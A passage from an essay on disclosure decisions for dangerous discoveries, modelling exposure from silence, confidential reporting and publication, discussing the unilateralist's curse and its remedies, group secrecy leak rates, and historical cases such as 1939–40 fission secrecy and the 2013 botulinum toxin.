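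With that estimate, silence looks far better. If defenders notice after a month and then need ten weeks for a fix, silence about a fixable finding leads to 0.18 years of exposure instead of 3.68. Telling the recipient still leads to less exposure, but the difference is now so small that it justifies the risk of a leak only if s exceeds 0.96. Publishing is never better than silence, since it means at least 0.2 years of exposure.

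No other assumption changes the result so much, and Rescorla admits that there are no good data on it. The long average life of the flaws in RAND's study suggests that a month is too short for some attackers, though the developers who held those flaws may have used them sparingly. A discoverer should therefore consider how noticeable an attack would be. Criminals who break into thousands of computers quickly reveal the flaw, but a spy who reads one official's messages may not. Early notice is little help in the biologist's case, because a doctor can recognise the new disease only after a patient has caught it.

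Honest people may also find the flaw, and if one of them reports it before any attacker finds it, the first discoverer's silence does no harm. Published rediscovery rates mostly count these honest finders, so a high rate is a weaker argument against silence than it seems.

### Exposure, damage and benefit

A year of exposure can do a great deal of damage or none. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports a count of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI and made public in the first half of 2026. Only 14 of them, or 1.3%, had confirmed attacks, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. If exposure is equally likely to lead to an attack under all three choices, a low rate of attack lowers the expected harm of every choice but does not change the thresholds.

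A year of exposure probably does less damage under silence than after publication, because only those who found the flaw themselves can use it, while publication informs every attacker who reads the notice. If it does a quarter of the damage, publishing beats silence only when s exceeds 0.93, up from 0.65. The threshold for telling the recipient stays at 0.46 as long as leaks from the recipient reach a similarly small group.

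The discoverer should weigh the benefits of the knowledge against this harm. In *Towards an Economic Analysis of Disclosure*, Adam Shostack lists who gains and who loses when a flaw becomes public. Skilled users can test whether their own systems are vulnerable, and companies that sell security tools can add a check for the flaw. But the maker has to judge whether a patch is worth writing, and many users have to decide whether to install it. If the discoverer thinks that publishing does as much good as preventing one year of exposure, the threshold for choosing publication over silence falls from 0.65 to 0.54.

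Some of these benefits can wait. Shostack observes that academic researchers need high-quality, working attack code but don't need it quickly, since they can test a new defence as well against a month-old attack as against a fresh one. Such benefits are a reason to publish eventually but do little to justify publishing before the fix.

### When one attack is enough

Exposure is a good measure of harm that accumulates steadily, such as thefts from vulnerable computers, where two years of attacks do roughly twice the damage of one. The harm from a pandemic does not accumulate this way. Even in software, a few events can account for most of the damage. In *Paper announcement*, Franz objected to Rescorla's analysis, arguing that one major exploit may do as much damage as thousands or even millions of smaller ones.

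For a single catastrophe, the discoverer should compare the three choices by the probability that attackers learn the finding before a fix arrives, which is 1 − e^(−gt). With the original numbers, attackers have a 63% chance of learning it within ten years if she tells nobody. If she tells the recipient, the chance is 14% for a fixable finding and 95% for an unfixable one. If she tells everyone, the chance is 100% whether or not the finding is fixable.

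Telling the recipient is now better than silence when s exceeds 0.39, down from 0.46. Publishing no longer beats silence, however likely a fix is, because a fix that takes ten weeks can't help people who die in the first week. This assumes that attackers can act before the fix is ready. If building the weapon takes a year, a discoverer who is sure of the ten-week fix can publish safely. The biologist can't count on such a delay, because her method needs only widely available equipment.

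### Keeping the choice open

The comparison so far is based on the discoverer staying silent for the whole period, but someone who keeps quiet now can still speak later. A confidential report is almost as hard to take back as a publication, because an official can't unlearn what she has read.

Economists found the same asymmetry in environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) is one source of the idea that keeping an irreversible choice open has a value of its own, now called quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that its owners can either preserve or clear for farming. Nobody yet knows how valuable the forest's ecology is. In the chapter's invented figures, if the owners wait and the ecology turns out to be valuable, preserving the forest is worth 320 and clearing it 140. If the ecology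 turns out to be worth little, clearing is still worth 140 but preserving only 60. Owners who wait can choose the better option in either case, but clearing the forest at once rules out preserving it later.

The economist Anthony Fisher later gave a short proof that this value cannot be negative, in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). He compares someone who will learn the facts before making the second decision with someone who must base it on average results. The first person can pick the best action in each possible case, and the average of those results is never lower than the average result of any single action chosen in advance. The gain comes entirely from learning, so the option to decide later has no value if nothing more can be found out.

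The same reasoning applies to a discoverer who thinks her finding is equally likely to be fixable or not. With the original numbers, telling the recipient at once leads to an average of 3.43 years of exposure and permanent silence leads to 3.68, so telling is the better of those two choices. But suppose she could find out whether the finding is fixable by studying it privately for a year. She would then tell the recipient if it is, for a total exposure of 0.13 years, and stay silent if it isn't, for 3.68 years. The average is 1.90 years, a little more than half the exposure from telling at once.

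Part of that improvement comes from the delay alone. If she waited a year, learned nothing and told the recipient anyway, her expected exposure would be 3.18 years, because an unfixable secret would have one year less in which to leak. Learning accounts for the other 1.28 years of the gain, which is the option value. Waiting without learning gains her little, so she needs a plan for finding out, such as a test she can run alone or a question to a specialist that doesn't reveal the finding.

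Waiting also risks irreversible harm, since attackers may make the discovery in the meantime. The OECD chapter describes the same problem with climate change. Governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they can't recover, but the warming that occurs while they wait may also be permanent. If r is 1 instead of 0.1, telling the recipient at once results in 4.65 years of exposure, while studying for a year first results in 4.86, even though the study gives a perfect answer. A discoverer who expects rivals to reach the same result soon should limit her inquiries to a few weeks.

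## Checking one's judgement against others'

The exposure model depends on the discoverer's estimates of things like how likely a fix is and how soon attackers will catch up. Even a careful person's estimates will sometimes be too hopeful or too gloomy. If several people have the finding and any of them can publish it, the hopeful mistakes matter more, because one person publishing ends the secrecy for everyone.

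In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it uses, so an explosive chain reaction might be possible. He decided to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that physicists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. When war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call it plausible that other physicists had noticed the same thing and kept quiet for similar reasons. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak.

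### Why the most optimistic person decides

Suppose N people each have the finding, and publishing it would have a true net value V* for the world, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each person cares only about the common good and publishes if she estimates the value to be above zero. Her estimate is V* plus a random error that is independent of the others' errors. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x.

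If V* is negative, a person stays silent unless her error is large enough to lift her estimate above zero. She therefore stays silent with probability F(−V*), and all N people do so with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one of them wrongly publishes is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Let V* be −1 and let the errors follow a standard normal distribution, so that a person publishes by mistake only if they overestimate the value by more than one standard deviation. One person does so 16% of the time. With two people the chance that somebody publishes is 29%, with four it is 49.9%, with five 57.8% and with ten 82%. (Bostrom and colleagues say it passes 50% at four, which is slightly too high.) Nobody in this example is selfish or reckless, and the estimates aren't biased towards publishing. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to move further above the true value as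 the group grows, even though the average tends to be close to it. The same problem in auctions is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

The same problem doesn't arise when publication would do good. If V* is +1, the finding stays hidden only if all five people underestimate V* by enough to keep quiet, which happens about once in ten thousand cases.

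This may apply to the biologist even if she knows of nobody else who has noticed, because she would not have heard of anyone who noticed and kept quiet. If the discovery took only ordinary equipment and ordinary work, she should assume that a few others have made it and treat their silence as some evidence against publishing.

The formula overstates the danger if people make the same mistakes. If five researchers all trust the same faulty review article, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is not much higher than it would be for a single researcher. Consulting them would also help little, for the same reason.

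### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that someone in this position should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group's bias would disappear if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to follow it.

The most obvious way to check one's judgement is for everyone with the finding to share their evidence and reasoning. But they may not know who the others are, and well-informed people often still disagree after a long discussion. Consultation is especially awkward when the question is whether to disclose something. A biologist who asks ten colleagues whether her method should stay secret, and explains it so that they can judge, has disclosed it to ten more people.

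People can also correct their own estimates without speaking to anyone. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than she thinks the item is worth, because she will win only if everyone else values it less. Similarly, a discoverer can ask how good publication would look if her estimate were the most favourable. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the estimate each person should require before publishing when true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution. Someone who alone has the finding should publish if her estimate is above zero. If two people have it, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four do, above 1. To make this correction, a discoverer usually has to estimate how many others have the finding. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the correction is often feasible, because real people calculate far less well than the model's ideal reasoners and can seldom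 express the value of a decision as a simple number.

The remaining remedy is to keep one's own opinion but let a group rule settle the action, an approach summed up in the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps, such as letting the tallest person decide. More realistically, people could follow existing laws and customs or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each could imagine how such a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines. National laws help less with a danger that crosses borders, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest. Deferring to an authority that the discoverer distrusts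 raises further problems.

The table shows results from the same model for five people. The first column of percentages is for a publication with a value of −1, and the second is for one with a value of +1. The best threshold for five people is about 1.13.

| Rule | Harmful finding gets published | Useful finding stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own estimate | 57.8% | under 0.1% |
| Each acts only above the best threshold | 8.0% | 5.1% |
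| The tallest decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| The group acts on its average estimate | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Voting and averaging do best because they use everyone's information, but they require the five to find each other. The threshold requires no contact and still prevents most of the harm.

A vote also requires deciding who should take part. People who would suffer from a pandemic have a claim to a say in whether to publish a method for starting one, but they can't judge the method without learning it. The earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) suggests an imaginary vote. The experts picture a world in which outsiders already know the finding, and ask whether most of those outsiders would want it released in the actual world, where few people know it. The paper also warns that those able to act are a skewed sample, because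 anyone who saw the danger early and abandoned the research never became able to publish. A poll of people with the finding therefore leaves out some of the most cautious judges.

### If everyone allows for the curse

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, accepts the formula but points out that it applies to people who act naively on their own impressions. The post takes its method from theory that Feddersen and Pesendorfer published in 1998. In the post's model, publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each of n people forms an impression of which it is, and is right with probability p.

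Suppose everyone publishes if her impression is favourable. Someone with a favourable impression can reason that her choice matters only if nobody else publishes. But if nobody else publishes, all the others must have unfavourable impressions. In that case the probability that publishing is good is

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2)).

Suppose several people know of a discovery, and each will disclose it if her own impression favours doing so. One person's choice matters only if all the others stay silent, which means their impressions were against disclosure. If disclosure is equally likely to do good or an equal amount of harm, and each person's impression is independent and 75% accurate, the chance that she is right to disclose is 25% with three people and less than one in a million with 15. She would do better to stay silent, so acting on one's own impression is not an equilibrium, meaning a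 set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone.

This reasoning does not justify permanent silence, however, because if everyone followed it and said nothing whatever their impressions, she would learn nothing from the others' silence and should trust her own impression. The post resolves this by having each person with a favourable impression publish with a probability that makes the others' silence just informative enough to leave her indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If there are 15 people, their impressions are 75% accurate, and they are willing to publish whenever publication is more likely good than bad, that probability is about 15%.

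Randomising is much better than naive behaviour, but the results are still poor. If each of the 15 people acted on their own impression, a harmful finding would be released 98.7% of the time. If they randomise, they release it 43% of the time and keep a useful one hidden 18% of the time. On average they make a mistake 30% of the time, compared with 25% if one person, chosen in advance, decides for all. Adding more people barely helps, since the chance of releasing a harmful finding levels off at about 42%. A majority vote among the 15 is wrong only 1.7% of the time.

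The 50% threshold is also too low for the biologist, since it would make sense only if a needless secret were as bad as a pandemic. If she would publish only when 90% sure that publishing was right, an impression that is 75% reliable could never justify it, however many others had the finding.

The post cites evidence that some people reason roughly this way, including firms bidding in federal auctions. Those firms bid repeatedly and lose their own money when they overpay. A discoverer may face the decision only once and never find out what the right answer was.

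### What people do in experiments

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) examines how people behave when any one of them can impose a risky outcome on everybody. It reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847 more. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to written scenarios, while laypeople played games for money. The people able to act always shared a goal but had different information about whether acting would serve it.

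Baldava reconstructs one game in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation written for a modelling course. One of two boxes holds a reward. The group opens Box A unless at least one member chooses Box B, in which case everyone must accept Box B. Each player gets a private hint about which box to open, and the hint's strength, from 51 to 100, is the percentage chance that it is right. Players decide in advance how strong a hint must be before they will act on it.

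Players in larger groups should demand much stronger hints before opening Box B, but they demand only slightly stronger ones. In Baldava's approximation of the results for a one-cent reward, the average player requires a hint strength of about 76 in a group of three and 77 in a group of 40, while the equilibrium threshold rises from about 75 to 96. If all 40 players used a threshold of 77, they would wrongly open Box B about nine times in ten when the reward was in Box A, compared with about one time in twenty at the equilibrium threshold. Baldava fitted curves to published data, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they agree with what Lewis, Allen and colleagues report. People often act when their own information makes acting look only slightly better than not acting, even though others may know more.

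A second, opposing motive is that people dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes decline to act even when acting looks worthwhile. This aversion is usually too weak to prevent the curse, but it reduces excessive action when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high. In Baldava's version, a reward of one dollar raises the average threshold by 4.4 points, which makes players in a group of three slightly more cautious than they should be.

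The biologist probably belongs to a small group with very high stakes, so fear of blame may already be holding her back. If so, she may be cautious enough, and she should be careful not to correct for the curse twice.

### Does history favour people who act alone?

Another forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that lone dissenters have done a great deal of good, among them Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov. Bostrom and colleagues largely concede the historical point. In their working paper, they admit that the principle seems to require Galileo to obey the Church, and they call this embarrassing for the argument. In the published version, they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most officials who could have leaked them presumably thought that nobody should.

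Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures. In 1859, for example, Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia for "a touch of home" and some hunting, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues add that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone brought them closer to the right balance. In the working paper, they also suggest that humanity may have been lucky. The outcomes of many gambles on science and innovation may be so closely linked that they amount to one large bet, which humanity has won so far.

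The heroes are also poor guides for a discoverer because they don't fit the model, which assumes that everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about the facts. A commenter on the post points out that Galileo and the Church had different values, and that many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret were involved in what the papers revealed. None of the heroes released something irreversible that could kill millions. Semmelweis urged doctors to wash their hands, which any hospital could try and then abandon, and Petrov is famous for restraint, having decided that a missile alarm was false.

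The post acknowledges that sharing weapons technology calls for extra caution, but says that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor there. That seems too confident. In 1979 staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. They believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and that the public benefit outweighed the help to countries that wanted the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues note that until the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know the mechanism, and each had decided not to reveal it.

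The post is more persuasive about the pressures that already discourage people from acting alone, such as loyalty, conformity and the punishment of dissenters. Where those are strong, asking for more conformity could make decisions worse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a way to tell when the correction is worth making. A chemist whose screening turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch that problem. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, which lack such a safeguard. The biologist's method has no trial stage between publication and use, so she can't rely on somebody else to catch her mistake.

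### When one person can block

If only one person will ever be able to publish, the decision can't fall to the most optimistic of several people. The discoverer may still be wrong, but she need not discount her judgement for the number of people involved. This exception is narrow because later discoverers count too. If five people make the same discovery over twenty years and each decides alone, the finding is as likely to be published eventually as if all five had it today.

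The bias reverses when any one member of a group can block something useful. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so the most pessimistic of the five decides. The formula is the same with the signs reversed. If the biologist consults five people about a disclosure with a true value of +1 and gives each a veto, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is 57.8%.

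A discoverer who waits for everyone to agree exchanges one bias for another. This can do harm when the problem is fixable, because one nervous colleague could keep her from warning the only people able to fix it. Agreement from a bare majority is a reasonable standard for a confidential report to a discreet recipient. She could require more for full publication, since a mistake would be harder to contain.

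### Whom to ask, how many and what to tell them

A good adviser knows enough to judge the finding but tends to make different mistakes from the discoverer. Friends are inclined to be kind, and colleagues on the same project want the paper published too. Armstrong similarly complains that scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them responded to challenges by relying on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities were close to their own. The biologist would learn more from someone who develops vaccines, or from an editor who has dealt with sensitive papers, than from a colleague in her own lab. She should also prefer people who could not publish the method themselves. An adviser who could publish it is one more person who might release it out of optimism, and in the example above, going from one such person to two raises the risk from 16% to 29%.

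The first few advisers help the most. Suppose the discoverer and her advisers are each right 75% of the time, make independent mistakes and decide by majority. Alone, she is wrong 25% of the time. With two advisers the group is wrong 16% of the time, with four 10% and with six 7%. Suppose also, to use an invented figure, that each adviser has a 3% chance of leaking the finding, and that a leak is as bad as a wrong decision. The first two advisers reduce mistakes by nine percentage points and add about six points of leak risk. The next two reduce mistakes by only five points and add about the same leak risk as the first two, so she should stop at two.

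The discoverer should ask others separately, without giving her own view first. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) models people who keep receiving private evidence and can see what the others do. Because each person treats the others' choices as evidence, they may all keep choosing the wrong action even though their combined private evidence would have corrected it. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, who advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", points out that agreement between people who usually think differently is stronger evidence than agreement between people who think alike.

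She should also be honest about why she is asking, because an adviser chosen to share the blame may be no use for finding errors. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* gives the example of a doctor who records her colleagues' agreement with a diagnosis and is then better protected against regret and a malpractice claim.

The hardest part is describing the finding without giving it away. A vague account is safer but makes the answers less reliable. Suppose the discoverer is right 75% of the time, and vagueness reduces each adviser's accuracy from 75% to 60%. A majority vote between her and two advisers would then be wrong 28% of the time, compared with 25% if she decided alone. Three such advisers would all have to disagree with her to outweigh her own impression.

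The biologist will usually do better to ask narrow questions that people can answer well without knowing the finding. She could ask a vaccine specialist how long it would take to protect most of a country against an unfamiliar virus. She could ask someone at a health agency who handles sensitive reports and how many people would see one. The answers would give her the numbers for the exposure model without her having to describe the method. She should still ask different people and mix these questions with other routine ones, because someone who got the whole list from a biologist might guess what she has found.

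With an idea hazard, even naming the topic may reveal too much, so the discoverer can ask others only how they have handled sensitive findings. For the rest, she can rely on a higher threshold or an imaginary vote. When a judgement depends on the dangerous detail, she should first ask one well-chosen person whether they are willing to hear it and keep it secret, because once she has told them, they can no longer refuse to hear it.

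## Telling nobody

Even if the biologist never publishes her finding, it could get out through her notebooks or through colleagues who know roughly what she was working on, and people may ask why the project didn't end in a paper. She should stop any work that would make the method easier or more reliable, because each new result is one more thing to hide. She can still privately study whether anyone could defend against the method.

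She also has to be careful with messages, even those that only say a secret exists. In January 1939 a secretary at Columbia University mistakenly opened a telegram addressed to a visiting physicist. It said that the experiments of Frédéric Joliot, a physicist in Paris, were secret. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard heard about it and guessed, correctly, that Joliot's group was working on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. In *Scientists with a secret*, a history of the physicists' attempts at secrecy, Weart writes that the telegram may have been about something else.

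Colleagues who keep quiet may harm their careers. Szilard thought it unfair to ask this of physicists who were not yet established, and suggested a fund to supplement their salaries. He also proposed that authors submit their papers to journals as usual, so they could later prove who was first, and that the journals delay printing them. In 1940 he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. If the biologist has a student on the project, she should find him another topic for his degree.

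Finally, she should decide what would end her silence, such as a rival's announcement, a suspicious outbreak or a new drug that makes the problem fixable. She should also set a date to review the decision, because her original reasons may turn out to be wrong even if none of these things happens.

### Can a group keep a secret?

Randall's first premise is that a secret held by more than one person will get out. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives a way to quantify this. Grimes wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have been exposed long ago.

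Suppose N people know a secret, and each has a probability p of revealing it in any year, deliberately or by accident. The probability that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate, so the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]).

For a small group, the expression in square brackets is almost exactly pN, so doubling either the number of people or the number of years roughly doubles the risk, as long as the risk is low.

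Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was. For PRISM, the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency and six years of secrecy, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same figure, with 6,700 people and 25 years. The third secret was unsound forensic work at the FBI, which the chemist Frederic Whitehurst exposed. With 500 people and six years, p is about 60 times higher, at 245 in a million.

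At the PRISM rate, a secret known to ten people has a 0.04% chance of exposure within ten years, and one known to 5,000 people has an 18% chance. The table compares these chances with those at the FBI rate, and at what the FBI rate would be if only the laboratory's 28 hair analysts had known the secret.

| Source of the per-person rate | 2 people | 10 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 30,000 people | 0.01% | 0.04% | 18% |
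| FBI, 500 people | 0.5% | 2.4% | 99.9% |
| FBI, 28 people | 8% | 35% | almost 100% |

The paper drew criticism within days. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) pointed out that some of the curves showed the chance that a conspiracy had already been exposed falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes had used a formula for a constant rate in cases where the conspirators gradually die. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the error, which did not affect groups of constant size. Another reader objected that nobody could derive a general value of p from three cases when one estimate was over 50 times the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

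Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes more serious objections. Grimes used only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't, so his p may be too high. He also counted whole institutions as conspirators when far fewer people may have known, which would make p too low. The cases also aren't much alike. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their results in medical journals, so they weren't keeping the study secret from other doctors.

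Grimes defends the large headcounts as deliberately generous to the conspirators. That is cautious when debunking a conspiracy theory, but a discoverer who needs a secret to last should assume smaller headcounts and use the higher leak rates that result. Grimes also measured exposure to the public, while a discoverer can be hurt by a single attacker who learns the secret and tells nobody. Hagen points out that confessions often fail to convince the public that a conspiracy existed, but an attacker who hears of a dangerous method can try it to see whether it works.

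Even so, Randall's premise is too strong for small groups. Ross calculates in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that 100 people have only about a 4% chance of exposure in a century at Grimes's preferred rate. At the highest leak rate in the table, two people have a 92% chance of keeping a secret for ten years. The earlier exposure model assumed a leak rate of 0.2 per year for a recipient. A group would need about 50 people to reach that rate at the table's highest rate, or about 900 at the FBI rate based on 500 people. The biologist should worry less about her one trusted adviser than about how many people in an agency would read her report.

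### When others find the same thing

Keeping a result secret, even perfectly, doesn't help if another laboratory publishes it. Szilard had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and the idea of secrecy in science was foreign to them.

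The discovery of fission made the question urgent, because a bomb might be possible if each splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons to split others. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that it might become necessary to stop publication, and that he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, wrote to Joliot without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and the French assumed Szilard had given up. In March they published evidence that fission does release neutrons.

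By then Szilard was making progress in America. Fermi had answered his first request for secrecy with "Nuts!", but agreed to accept a majority decision and asked the *Physical Review* to delay Columbia's papers. A group in Washington promised to withhold its future results, and two prominent British physicists supported the plan. At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed the French to ask them to join. They replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the Washington group's results had already appeared in the American press. Szilard explained that those results concerned a harmless side effect, but Joliot answered that his opinion was "to publish now".

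Weart reconstructs several reasons for the refusal. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team needed to be first in order to raise money for industrial nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. They also doubted that papers circulating privately in four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

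On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

The plan failed because it needed everyone's agreement and Joliot withheld his. He may have overestimated the competition. He and Fermi both believed that physicists everywhere were working on the problem, but according to Weart, only their two groups were doing this kind of experiment. A discoverer who assumes that rivals are close behind should try to name them. It is less clear how much time the plan could have gained, because German chemists had helped to discover fission, and *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of the public reaction, says it was common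 knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer.

### When people notice the silence

The outbreak of war changed some minds. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors asking them to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before publication. The committee approved harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers later, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

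In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped to discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. In 1942, as an army lieutenant, he came across recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts. The lack of any American response to his 1940 discovery may also have mattered. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet programme's leader, as recalling that it helped to convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb.

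Stalin had other warnings besides Flerov's letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence reported the British and American effort shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. According to the Wilson Center's introduction to a letter from Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet programme, scientists and intelligence reports prompted Stalin to start the programme on a small scale in late 1942 or early 1943. So the letter may have hastened the decision, but the Soviets would probably have learned of the Western project without it.

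Flerov could draw his conclusion because he knew the field and expected its papers to keep coming. Nobody expects papers on a dangerous topic from a lone biologist who has never published on it, unless her earlier papers already point towards it. If a famous laboratory drops its main project halfway, though, people in the field can notice that its papers have stopped. Its members would attract less attention by finishing the harmless parts of the work and moving on to a related question.

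### Mistakes that nobody can correct

In 2013 Californian researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in about 40 years, which they had found through a case of infant botulism. They believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, they withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could make the toxin before someone had developed an antitoxin. The choice seems to have been largely their own, since Korch (2014) wrote in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* that his organisation had not recommended withholding the sequence.

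The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose own bird flu work had caused a similar dispute, asked why the authors hadn't waited for an antitoxin before publishing anything. The health journalist Helen Branswell reported his objection and the reply from an editor at the journal that the discovery was important enough to tell other scientists about at once.

The alarm turned out to be mistaken. GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014) reports that scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention waited two years to receive the bacterial strain. When they tested it, the antitoxin already in the government's emergency stockpile neutralised the toxin. But *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, reports that existing antitoxins work much less efficiently against this toxin than against standard botulinum toxins. The review also describes the toxin as a hybrid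 of known types. Outside experts with the sequence might have noticed this sooner and doubted that the toxin needed a new antitoxin.

Most of the delay seems to have come from waiting for the strain rather than from the missing sequence. But the condition for releasing the sequence was also flawed, because the researchers were waiting for someone to develop an antitoxin when one that worked was already in storage. Other scientists found the mistake because the researchers had published the toxin's existence. If they had told nobody, they might still believe it had no remedy. The biologist's conditions for ending her silence should therefore include a test of her belief that her finding can't be fixed. She should also check periodically whether new drugs or new evidence have changed that.

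### When silence is the best choice

Despite these failures, silence may still make sense when a finding is unfixable and few other people are close to making it. In the exposure model, silence about such a finding led to far less harm than publication, and telling a recipient only added a risk of leaks. The secret also doesn't have to last for ever. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies succeed with temporary and imperfect secrecy.

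The physicists' silence in 1940 shows how valuable a few years of secrecy can be. That spring Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's suitability for a nuclear reactor and found that it would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked him to keep it secret. Later that year German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable, and turned to a much scarcer material that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can confirm that, but a published American figure would at least have given the Germans a reason to check their own.

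Silence worked here because the measurement was difficult, few groups could make it, and the Allies needed only to stay ahead until the war ended. Even then, it was easily broken. In May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to hold back a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner did not realise it. The next month two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that route without seeing its connection with fission.

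If the biologist has good reason to think that nobody else is close to her finding, she may gain several years by saying nothing. She can use that time to work for defences against many diseases, such as faster vaccine production, without explaining what prompted her interest.

### The people left at risk

Silence also raises a moral objection, because it leaves people exposed to a danger they might have avoided if warned. The Tuskegee study shows how strong this objection can be. From 1932 the US Public Health Service observed African-American men in Alabama who had syphilis, and concealed the diagnosis from them. By the late 1940s doctors knew that penicillin cured the disease, but the researchers did not offer it. The study continued until 1972, when Peter Buxtun exposed it. He had learned of it while working for the service.

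Telling the men would have helped them get treatment, and would not have helped anyone hurt them or anybody else. The biologist, by contrast, knows of no remedy, and she cannot explain the method to everyone at risk without also explaining it to people who would use it. People who aren't told have not agreed to the risk they face, but neither have those who would die if her warning led to a pandemic. A right to be warned gives her little reason to give a warning that makes the danger much worse.

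Some people will think she owes the public the truth even if the public can do nothing with it. People who know of a danger can also spend their time differently or demand that their government look for a defence. Secrecy causes real losses in both respects, but they seem small compared with a large increase in the chance of a pandemic. Many people also think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. On that view, she bears more responsibility for an attack that uses her paper than for one by somebody who made the discovery independently. This argument for secrecy is much weaker for a company that hides a defect in its own product, because the company created the danger.

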